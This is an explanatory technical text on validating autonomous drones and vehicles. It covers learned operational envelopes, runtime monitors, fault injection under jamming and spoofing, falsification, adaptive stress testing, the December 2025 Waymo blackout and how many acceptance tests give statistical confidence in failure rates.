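Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, start from recorded conditions, each a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the records into those that belong in the envelope and those that don't, and set some of the good ones aside.
2. Merge good records that are too close together for the sensors to tell apart, so that an hour of hovering doesn't count as thousands of conditions.
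3. Give each remaining good record a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide bells, and isolated records get narrow ones.
4. Combine the scores, then narrow the most influential bells until every bad record scores below a chosen limit.
5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose the score that a condition needs to count as inside.

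If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the score that record $i$ contributes at condition $x$, the combined score is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

Contributions of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so several nearby records together count for more than any one of them. Step 5 uses conformal prediction, in which engineers choose how often the envelope may wrongly exclude a good condition, for example 10% of the time.

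The new method was compared with a *convex hull*, the shape a sheet would take if stretched tightly around all the records. Like four separate ranges, a hull covers any hole in the data. One test used data from a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with the records removed from a region declared forbidden. The hull still accepted 54.7% of the points tried in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden points.

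On simple artificial shapes, established statistical methods told the inside of the envelope from the outside about as well as this method did. Its main advantage is that the same records always produce the same envelope, regardless of their order, which should make an inspector's work easier.

With the 10% setting, the method also missed many permitted conditions, recognising only 59% of them for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of either envelope. The 10% applies only to new records that resemble the old ones. Most of the method's errors were rejections of permitted conditions, and more than 99% of the conditions it accepted were permitted.

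The method was less reliable when there were few records and many attributes. In a sparse artificial test with five attributes and a fixed cut-off score, the overlap between the envelope produced by the default setting and the true envelope was under 3% of their combined volume. A different setting raised this to 59%.

The more serious problem is that the envelope covers the conditions where data exist, which may not be safe. If the inspection drone once flew over wet steel in low sun and happened to avoid an accident, that record places the combination inside the envelope. Records of unsafe operation exclude only conditions similar to their own. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the derived envelope as one piece of evidence to support experts rather than replace them. They haven't tested what happens when conditions change between development and use, or when records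 are wrongly labelled.

### Learned monitors and their alarms

Torfah and colleagues learn from outcomes instead. They simulated 500 runs of an aircraft steered by TaxiNet, in varied weather and at different times of day, and checked throughout whether it stayed within 2.5 m of the centre line. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would meet this requirement in at least 8 of 10 steps, starting after a gap of 5 steps. The gap, called the *prediction horizon*, is meant to give a fallback controller time to act.

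A program then learned a decision tree, which predicts the label through a series of simple questions about conditions the aircraft can observe in operation. The tree did not use the camera images or the network's own output, because those were in doubt.

The first tree used the weather, the time and the starting position, and mostly raised alarms on clear afternoons. The aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near a marker where long skid marks covered the centre line. The first tree could not have learned to warn of this because skid marks were not among its inputs. A second tree, which had that input, raised an alarm after ten steps on such a patch, and a simulated pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. Torfah and colleagues show example runs of the finished monitors but give no error rates, so it is hard to say how good the monitors are.

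A *false alarm* is one raised when the system would have stayed safe, and a *missed alarm* is a failure to raise one before a violation. Missed alarms are usually worse, so Torfah and colleagues weighted the training to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed ones. But if too many alarms are false, an operator will soon stop paying attention. Suppose the drone becomes unsafe on 10 flights in 1,000, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also raises an alarm on 10% of the other 990. That gives 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 is real.

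In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) tested a simulated car that braked whenever a learned monitor predicted, one second ahead, a collision with a parked car. In the hardest scenario, where the car had to pull out from behind the parked one, the car had few collisions, but in some rounds of training the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run. In an easier scenario, every remaining collision followed an alarm that came too late. Cluitmans concludes that decision trees suit simple scenarios and that more complex ones need a different kind of classifier.

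Other monitors flag camera images that look unlike the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that testers should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and badly wrong about an ordinary one.

### Conditions the drone can't measure

Some attributes are easy to write down but hard to detect. Torens and colleagues mention cloudiness, and the difference between cobblestones and concrete. Such a condition can sometimes be defined by what sensors measure, for example "light rain" as small drops falling at a low rate. The inspection drone has no wind gauge, but it can estimate the wind from how far it must tilt to stay in place. Weather reports can fill other gaps, though a report from an airport may not match the gusts beside a steel tower.

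A sensor's guarantee can also add an attribute to the envelope. In the braking system that Vin and colleagues analysed, the laser's accuracy is guaranteed only when it is not raining or snowing, so an engineer who relies on the guarantee has to find out whether it is. Torens and colleagues conclude that the learned component can't be used safely if no working sensor can determine whether a condition holds. For the drone, the cautious rule is to assume the worst value, so unknown lighting is treated as poor.

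This rule doesn't help when a sensor marks wrong data as valid. If the drone's receiver is spoofed at dusk in calm air, it still reports "valid", so the monitor looks up a combination of conditions that allows reduced function. The actual combination is one of the 20 outside the envelope.

### Leaving the envelope

The usual response to worsening conditions is to detect the change, restrict what the machine does and then, if necessary, bring it to a safe state. Detection should start before the machine reaches a limit. Torens and colleagues set warnings at 25 and 45 m, 5 m inside their drone's height limits. The score in Christensen and colleagues' method falls gradually, so engineers could set several warning levels on it.

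In the drone's table, any single change from a normal combination leads to another permitted combination. From every reduced combination, at least one single change takes the drone outside its envelope, so it slows down partly to be ready for the next failure. This protection fails when two things change together. A storm can bring darkness and strong wind at once, and a jammer can block both satellite navigation and the radio link. Either event can take the drone straight from normal operation to outside its envelope.

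Sometimes another component can take over before the machine has to stop. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describe an aircraft that follows the runway centerline using either of two neural networks, which perform well in different conditions. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other would and, if so, switches to it. If neither does, the monitor switches to a fallback controller. The design phases in each switch and has rules against switching back and forth.

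Engineers call the safe state at the end of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. For the drone, this is usually a landing. The fallback controller needs a wider envelope than the rest of the drone because it has to work in conditions where the other guarantees no longer hold. Tests of emergency landings in calm daylight would therefore provide little evidence that it works when needed.

A monitor can also detect a problem too late. If it takes 3 s to detect that satellite navigation has failed, the drone travels 45 m in that time at full speed, but only 15 m at 5 m/s. A gust may be over before any monitor can respond, so engineers have to treat gusts as part of the permitted wind and show that the drone can withstand them.

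Stopping may itself be dangerous. Torfah and colleagues suggest that TaxiNet's fallback could stop the aircraft, but an aircraft standing on a runway may be in the path of another that is landing. A car that stops in a motorway lane when fog closes in and a drone that lands on a busy road face a similar problem. Continuing slowly for a short distance outside the envelope can be safer than stopping at once. Engineers should decide before the flight whether the drone should stop or continue on each part of the route, since it may have no working radio link to ask for instructions.

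They can also add "a safe landing place within reach" to the envelope's attributes and plan only routes that meet this condition throughout. Some missions, such as carrying medicine across open water, can't meet it. Those missions have to rely mostly on a forecast made before take-off, with enough margin to cover the whole crossing.

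## How is behaviour tested under faults, jamming and deception?

The inspection drone's envelope assigns a response, such as slowing down or landing, to each loss. Engineers test these responses by deliberately causing the losses and watching what the drone does. They call this *fault injection*.

### A fault model

A *fault model* lists the ways in which part of a system can go wrong. It is most useful when it describes the effect on the rest of the system, because different causes, such as a steel structure and a jammer, can have the same effect. For position data, the effects are:

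| Effect | What the software receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No position | A timeout |
| Delayed | A correct but old position | The timestamp |
| Frozen | The same position repeatedly, with fresh timestamps | Accelerometers that register movement |
| Noisy | Positions scattered around the true one | The spread of the readings |
| Biased | Positions with a constant or slowly growing error | An independent measurement |
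| Plausible but false | A smooth track that the drone could have flown but didn't | A measurement the attacker can't influence |

A program can detect missing data just by checking whether messages arrive, but to detect a false position it needs other evidence of where the drone is. Plausibility checks miss a slow drift of 0.5 m/s, which reaches the controller's 5 m tolerance in 10 s.

According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), existing drone monitors check for discrete anomalies or a visible loss of performance. A slowly growing bias or slightly irregular timing can therefore affect the drone's stability for some time before the monitors react.

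A safety margin gives some protection against undetected errors. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a simulated drone had to stay inside a square while its sensor data was false in four ways. Noise caused no safety problem, and a small shift in the data was harmless because the drone kept a buffer along the edge. A buffer protects only against shifts up to its width, so testers should increase the shift until the drone either detects it or leaves the square.

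A fault model that covers only sensors would also be too narrow. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes how a team analysed the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the first flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One issue was that the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were sometimes ambiguous.

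### Simulation, hardware in the loop and live ranges

Engineers can inject the same fault in three settings:

| Setting | What is real | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The drone's software | Thousands of runs, including crashes | Anything the simulator models badly |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and flight computer, sometimes the sensors | Late messages, overloaded processors, restarts | Wind, vibration and radio reception on site |
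| Live range | The whole drone | The response of real receivers and antennas | Many repetitions, dangerous failures |

Most failures should turn up in simulation, where a crash does no damage. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a simulated drone that sometimes tried to fly through foliage its perception software had temporarily missed. The guide also warns that simulators tend to use generic models instead of detailed measurements of the particular system.

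A simulator can match reality well in ordinary flight and still model a failing receiver badly. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports nine drone manoeuvres, each flown 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality, with average success rates of 62.8% and 61.7%. The paper calls the two rates statistically equivalent, which is too strong, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The manoeuvres were also ordinary ones, such as forward flight and landing.

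Results from different test settings should therefore be reported separately. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports statistics only from simulated flights and presents its real flights, flown in a netted cage with a safety pilot, as demonstrations of feasibility.

Live tests of jamming and spoofing need a special site because the interference would otherwise disrupt everyone nearby. The largest open event is Jammertest, held each year at Bleik on the Norwegian island of Andøya. ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* reports that the 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, who watched how equipment on vehicles, drones, aircraft and vessels responded to real interference. According to GPS World, mountains to the east contain the signals. The organisers deal with the regulators.

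The site also limits how widely the results apply. *Jammertest 2024* (Bni Lam, Otero Villamide and colleagues, 2025) describes it as rural with open sky, apart from a limited canyon near the mountain. The inspection drone works beside steel structures that block and reflect satellite signals, so a good result at Bleik would be weak evidence of how it copes with interference near those structures.

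### A correct response or luck?

Suppose testers shift the drone's reported position by 40 m while it flies towards the boundary, and it stays inside. If the shift made the drone appear closer to the boundary than it was, a drone with no defence against spoofing would also pass, because it would brake early. Testers also have to shift the position the other way, so that the drone appears to have 40 m more room than it does.

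To distinguish a correct response from luck, a test should record:

- when the fault began and ended, and whether it actually reached the drone's software
- the true position, from an instrument that the fault doesn't affect
- the drone's own estimate, its stated error and its validity state
- the time of each change of mode, and what triggered it
- the commands, the wind and the software version

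If a drone lands safely during a spoofing test because its battery ran low, the test has not shown that it can handle spoofing. Testers can tell this only from the record of what triggered the landing. Where it is safe, they should also repeat the run with the protective response switched off. If the drone still stays inside the boundary, the test was too easy to show that the response works.

Measuring the true position accurately enough to judge a receiver's errors can be difficult. The receiver manufacturer u-blox reported stable positioning during one group of jamming tests at Jammertest 2025, and attributed small deviations to its reference system instead of its receiver. That may well be right, but a better reference system would have shown whether it was.

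Unmanned Systems Technology (2025) reported from the same event that a company's autopilot had kept a drone flying its mission "in every scenario". To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how many times each scenario was run and how far the drone strayed from its course.

### Falsification

Testers can't try every combination of fault, timing and weather, so they let a program look for the bad ones. *Falsification* is an automated search for a simulated run that violates a specification. It works in four steps:

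1. Engineers choose which parameters may vary and within what limits, such as the moment the satellite signal fails and the strength of the wind.
2. The program simulates a flight with one choice of parameters.
3. It computes the robustness value, which is negative if the flight violated the specification.
4. It picks new parameters that seem likely to give a lower value, and repeats from step 2 until it finds a negative value or runs out of time.

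For the drone's boundary invariant, the robustness value is the smallest distance between the drone and the boundary during the flight. An invented search might go like this:

| Run | Signal lost after | Wind | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 s | 3 m/s | 14 m |
| 2 | 35 s | 3 m/s | 6 m |
| 3 | 35 s | 7 m/s | 2 m |
| 4 | 38 s | 7 m/s | −1 m |

A plain pass or fail would have been identical for the first three runs and given no hint about where to look next.

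A search that only moves to lower robustness values can get stuck at a *local minimum*, where every small change raises the value, and miss a violation elsewhere. *Simulated annealing* reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a change that raises the value. A common version accepts an increase of $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$ and lowers $T$ as the search goes on. For an increase of 1 m, the probability is 61% when $T$ is 2 m and less than 1% when $T$ is 0.2 m, so the search explores widely at first and later moves mostly to lower values.

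Even so, searches often miss violations. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses formulas chosen because simulated annealing could falsify them between 55% and 90% of the time. At 55%, one search misses an existing violation 45% of the time, and three independent searches all miss it about 9% of the time. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, though repeating it from different starting points helps.

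Faster simulations let a team run more searches for violations. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) examines a drone flaw first reported in systems using the PX4 autopilot. A full simulation took over 24 s to reach the faulty condition, while a reduced model containing only the behaviour relevant to the property being checked took less than half a second. At those speeds, a thousand runs would take nearly seven hours in the full simulation and under ten minutes in the reduced model. Violations found in a reduced model should then be rerun in the full simulation, in case the simplification caused them.

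Real incidents are good starting points for tests. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that recreates a real drone flight in simulation and then searches for harder variants of it. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports on Surrealist's use with industrial robots. All eight questionnaire respondents rated it effective at finding unknown failures, but one would still retest the behaviour in the real world.

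### Adaptive stress testing on a commercial truck

Falsification looks for any violation within the chosen limits, even one that would almost never occur, whereas *adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely one. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to choose a disturbance $a_t$ at each step of a simulation. Engineers supply a model $p$ of how likely each disturbance is.

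Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. The program that chooses the noise receives this reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the truck has collided} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ \log p(a_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

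Here $d_{\min}$ is the closest the truck came to the other vehicle, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are penalties that the engineers set. Unlikely noise reduces the reward at every step, and failing to cause a collision brings a large penalty at the end. The best strategy is therefore to cause a collision with the most likely noise that can produce one.

The team compared this method with random noise and with a second learned method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far. They trained both learned methods for 1,000 runs before the evaluation below. A log-probability closer to zero means the noise is more likely.

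| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 9 runs | −1,491 |

The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. Random noise never made the truck crash, though it was strong enough to make a simple textbook driving model crash in 40% of runs.

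Diffusion-based sampling found few collisions. Adaptive stress testing found many more, but they were less varied, with nearly all following one pattern, and they needed much less likely noise. The size of the penalty partly explains this. In the tuning runs, reducing $\alpha$ from 10,000 to 500 made the noise more likely but cut the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 45%. *Dynasto* (2026) argues that, in tests of self-driving cars, a search should find failures that are varied and plausible as well as numerous.

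Four of the nine collisions were not the software's fault, because to avoid them the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it couldn't do. Warner and colleagues count the other five as planner failures.

All of these results come from simulation, and the ranking by likelihood depends on how accurate the noise model is. The model draws new noise at each step, whereas a misaligned sensor makes the same error every time. A collision that the model treats as very rare could be common on a truck with such a sensor. The ranking is meaningless against an adversary, who can choose the disturbance and has no reason to choose a likely one. Adaptive stress testing therefore suits degraded conditions, while plain falsification is better for contested ones.

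### From 11,160 simulated flights to six real ones

*Fuzzing* runs a program on large numbers of randomly varied inputs, usually without a robustness value to guide the search. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) fuzzed their own search-and-rescue drones. They varied the timing of human commands, automatic safety responses and site-boundary breaches, and in some tests added wind, compass interference and satellite-navigation noise. A decision tree labelled each run as passed, failed or invalid. Invalid runs included those in which the drone never reached the situation under test. Without this label, those runs would have counted as passes.

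The 11,160 simulated tests took 248 hours and produced 77 failing runs, which the team reduced to 11 distinct cases. Three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the decision tree. Seven of the eight real faults involved mode changes, and one was in the autopilot. The drones' developers had found only one of the eight during 18 months of normal development, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

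One fault shows why a fault model should include timing. When the human pilot tried to take control during take-off, the drone ignored every command sent within the first second, 65% of those sent between 1 and 5 s, and none sent later, so a tester who always waited six seconds would have missed the problem.

The team then flew six of the cases on a real six-rotor drone, and four of the failures recurred. In one, the drone switched back and forth between landing and autonomous flight and nearly crashed before the safety pilot saved it. The two that didn't recur both involved the virtual boundary, which the simulator evidently modelled badly. Six flights are too few to estimate how often failures found in simulation also occur in real flight.

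The most important untested case for the inspection drone is satellite-navigation noise, which made the drone switch repeatedly between landing and taking off in simulation. Chambers and colleagues couldn't test this outdoors because they had no easy way to control satellite conditions there, which is a good reason to test such cases on a live range.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

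On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some halted in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large blackout. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The blackout caused a surge of these requests, and cars waited for answers while the queue grew. Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages.

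A test with a few cars can miss the long waits that build up when many cars request remote help. In a made-up example, ten remote workers each take two minutes per request, so together they can answer five a minute. The wait stays short at four requests a minute, but at six the queue grows by one every minute, and after an hour a new request waits about 12 minutes.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draw partly on Waymo's figures, report that the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo said it had 70 remote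 operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

A useful requirement would have been that no car blocks a road for more than a stated time, even if nobody answers its request. Testers could have checked this by delaying the reply to one car, which is a simple injected fault. To expose the queue, they would also have needed a fleet-scale test in which hundreds of simulated cars meet dark signals at once and share a realistic number of remote workers.

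Dispatchers had already called the same hotline five times during another city emergency, on 8 June 2025, and spent a total of 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The city now wants regulators to require companies to test their emergency plans in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road.

Waymo has since changed its software so that it can notify its cars of a regional outage and they needn't ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should greatly reduce the queue. But the notice has to reach the cars, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also disabled mobile networks. The next test should therefore combine a regional outage with a lost connection.

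### A survey drone without reliable navigation

In August 2020, Forbes reported that an investigation had blamed satellite-navigation interference for the crash of a survey drone in the United Kingdom. According to Chambers and colleagues, unreliable satellite and compass signals made the drone switch from the mode in which it holds its position to one in which it only keeps itself level. The operator, who didn't notice the switch at first, lost control, and the drone crashed.

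The automatic switch was reasonable, but it let the drone drift with the wind, so its safety depended on the operator taking over quickly. The missing requirement could be that the drone alerts the operator within 3 s of losing its position, and lands if the operator doesn't respond within another 5 s.

The test would remove the satellite and compass data together, in wind, without warning the operator. An operator who expects the fault will be watching for the mode change, so an announced test would probably have missed the problem. A simulator, or a second pilot who can step in, would keep the first attempts safe.

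### Adversaries who adapt

An adaptive adversary can look for attacks that a fixed list of tests leaves out. Jammertest's organisers share their test plans with participants, which makes results easier to compare but also lets a manufacturer prepare for those specific tests.

A defence can also create a new weakness. If the inspection drone lands whenever its camera and satellite position estimates disagree, an adversary can stop the inspection by causing a disagreement, without pushing the drone across the boundary, and can perhaps choose where it comes down. The drone would still pass a test that only checks whether it stays within the boundary, so testers should also record needless landings and where they happen.

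A *red team* tries to defeat the system as a real adversary might, without a script. The Department of Defense recommends using red teams on systems already in service, along with regular tests in realistic scenarios, because some weaknesses appear only in real use. When an attack succeeds, the engineers should add it to the tests they repeat after every software change. The red team should then attack the repaired system, since a defence against one false track may not work against a slightly different one.

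If a red team finds nothing, this shows that the team did not defeat this version of the system with the time, access and equipment it had. It doesn't give a probability that the next adversary will fail, because adversaries aren't a random sample and may know things the team didn't. The result is stronger evidence when the team had full access to the design, as the HACMS hackers did.

The owner can also check the team by planting a few known weaknesses in the test version. If the team misses most of them, its failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that none exist. Finding them all shows that the team can find weaknesses of those kinds, though the planted ones may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

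## How many acceptance tests does an envelope need?

Falsification and red teams look for faults, but they don't measure how often the drone would fail in ordinary use. Its owner needs *acceptance tests* before approving it for stated uses and conditions, and someone has to work out how many runs without a failure are enough.

### From the envelope to a test record

Take one of the 36 combinations, or cells, in the drone's envelope: moderate wind, good light, degraded satellite navigation and a working radio link. The drone may fly there with reduced function, at no more than 5 m/s. One acceptance test for this cell could look like this:

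| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Specification | Within 6 s of satellite navigation becoming degraded, the speed falls to 5 m/s or less and stays there until navigation is valid again. The drone never crosses the boundary. |
| Scenario | The drone flies at up to 15 m/s in a wind of 4 to 8 m/s. A program picks the route, the wind direction and the moment when testers weaken the satellite signal. |
| Pass criterion | Both requirements have positive robustness values, calculated from an independent track of the drone. If navigation never became degraded, the run is invalid and testers repeat it. |
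| Record | Software version, measured conditions, the program's choices, true and estimated positions, the time and cause of each mode change, and the verdict |

The 6 s limit allows 3 s to detect the loss, 0.4 s to react and 2 s to brake from 15 to 5 m/s, with 0.6 s to spare. Engineers should set the limit before the first run, because afterwards somebody will be tempted to explain away a slow response.

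### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the drone fails in a proportion $p$ of runs. The probability that it gets through $n$ runs without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a drone with an unacceptable failure rate to have at most a small chance $\alpha$ of doing that, so they need

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The inequality reverses because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, we set $p = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. This gives 298.07, so the drone needs 299 runs without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, $3/p$ is a good approximation of the number of runs needed.

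The 95% means that a drone that fails in 1% of runs would get through all 299 less than 5% of the time. The probability that a drone with 299 clean runs fails in less than 1% of runs also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The rule can also reject drones that meet the requirement. A drone that fails in 0.5% of runs meets it, but would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can allow for one failure by planning 473 runs, as long as they decide this beforehand. If they plan 299, see a failure and only then extend the test to 473, a drone with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

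Car makers use the same rule for distances. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 requires a car to drive a distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A_H$ without hazardous behaviour, where $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of such behaviour. The paper adds that the test must cover the relevant scenarios well enough, for example through carefully chosen routes.

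All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Shared weather can easily make outdoor runs dependent. Suppose testers fly ten runs a day for 30 days, and the weather makes each day's runs either all succeed or all fail. Then 300 runs without a failure count as only 30 independent ones, which bound the failure rate below 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what testers can still claim when a failure changes the chance that the next run fails.

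*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the evidence has to come from the same version of the software, so if engineers fix a bug after run 200, the count of test runs goes back to zero.

### Six jammed flights

Suppose 2% of the drone's flights meet jamming. If testers sample flights in proportion to real use, 299 runs include about six jammed ones. When all six are clean, the bound on the failure rate under jamming is

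$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

The drone could therefore fail in nearly two out of five jammed flights. If it never failed in other flights, its overall failure rate would be about 0.8%, so the claim of "below 1%" would be true but of no use to a customer whose site is next to a jammer.

To get 299 jammed flights by proportional sampling, testers would need about 14,950 runs. It is far cheaper to test jamming separately.

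### All 36 cells, or nine runs

Testing every cell of the envelope to the 1% level takes $36 \times 299 = 10{,}764$ runs, or about 1,800 hours at ten minutes each. In the 20 cells outside the envelope, a pass means the drone lands safely or stays on the ground.

If approval requires no failures in any cell, a drone that fails in 1% or more of runs in any cell will be approved at most 5% of the time. The protection is weaker if the owner approves each cell separately. If the drone fails in 1% of runs in each of 36 cells, nearly two cells would be wrongly approved on average. A good drone can also fail so long a test. One that fails once in 10,000 runs would complete all 10,764 without a failure only about a third of the time.

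At the other extreme, testers can aim for *pairwise coverage*, in which every level of each condition occurs at least once with every level of each other condition. The drone's four conditions have 37 such pairs, and nine runs can cover them all:

| Run | Wind | Satellite navigation | Light | Radio | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Valid | Poor | Lost | Reduced |
| 2 | Calm | Degraded | Good | Working | Reduced |
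| 3 | Calm | Invalid | Good | Working | Reduced |
| 4 | Moderate | Valid | Good | Working | Normal |
| 5 | Moderate | Degraded | Good | Lost | Reduced |
| 6 | Moderate | Invalid | Poor | Working | Outside |
| 7 | Strong | Valid | Good | Working | Reduced |
| 8 | Strong | Degraded | Poor | Working | Outside |
| 9 | Strong | Invalid | Good | Lost | Outside |

Testing every pair of conditions takes at least nine runs, because wind and satellite navigation alone can combine in nine ways. These few runs can catch a fault that always occurs when two conditions coincide, such as software that crashes whenever the radio link drops in poor light. They could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Covering every combination of three takes 18 runs.

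Pairwise coverage provides almost no evidence about failure rates. One clean run in a cell is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% there, and 27 cells get no run at all. The runs in the table also don't test how well the drone flies in moderate wind with invalid navigation. The envelope permits this if the light is good and the radio works, but the only run with that pair, run 6, takes place in poor light, where the drone should land.

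### Failure rates too low to test

Halving the permitted failure rate roughly doubles the number of runs, which soon makes testing impractical for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

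Butler and Finelli also examine ways around this. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate. In an experimental program, the rate fell from 0.98 failures per input to 0.0008 over six versions. On the fitted line, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Another way is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. The calculated failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low rates.

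Extrapolation is more useful for planning. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends such growth curves to estimate when a system will perform well enough, though it warns that most of them ignore changes in the environment. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) similarly say that trends in how often human drivers have to take over from test cars are valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions.

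*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the best-known application of this argument to cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

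Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and a later Waymo update reported over 270 million through June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than for human drivers in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

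This is strong evidence about injuries on those roads, which Quartz (2026) notes are all urban and mapped by the company beforehand. The evidence about deaths is still thin, because human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause only about three in 270 million miles. The figures also do not refute Kalra and Paddock, who said that test driving alone could not prove safety *before* release, because Waymo collected most of these miles while carrying passengers. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for every company, because crash rates require mileage figures, which only some operators publish (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

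### Importance sampling

One reply to these arguments is to test rare dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If $P(x)$ is how often condition $x$ occurs in real use and $Q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose the drone's testers jam half of 300 runs, although only 2% of real flights meet jamming. Each jammed run then gets a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. If 15 jammed runs fail and no others do, the estimate is $15 \times 0.04/300 = 0.2\%$. Proportional sampling would have included six jammed runs and probably no failures.

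The estimate depends on the assumption that 2% of real flights meet jamming. If 10% do, the same test results mean a failure rate of 1%.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests the method on a simulated car that must brake behind another. The designers' model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car managed only 3 m/s², so it crashed from a small set of starting positions near the edge of the region the model classified as safe. Cutting the error tenfold took about 100 times as many runs with plain sampling, but only about ten times as many with importance sampling.

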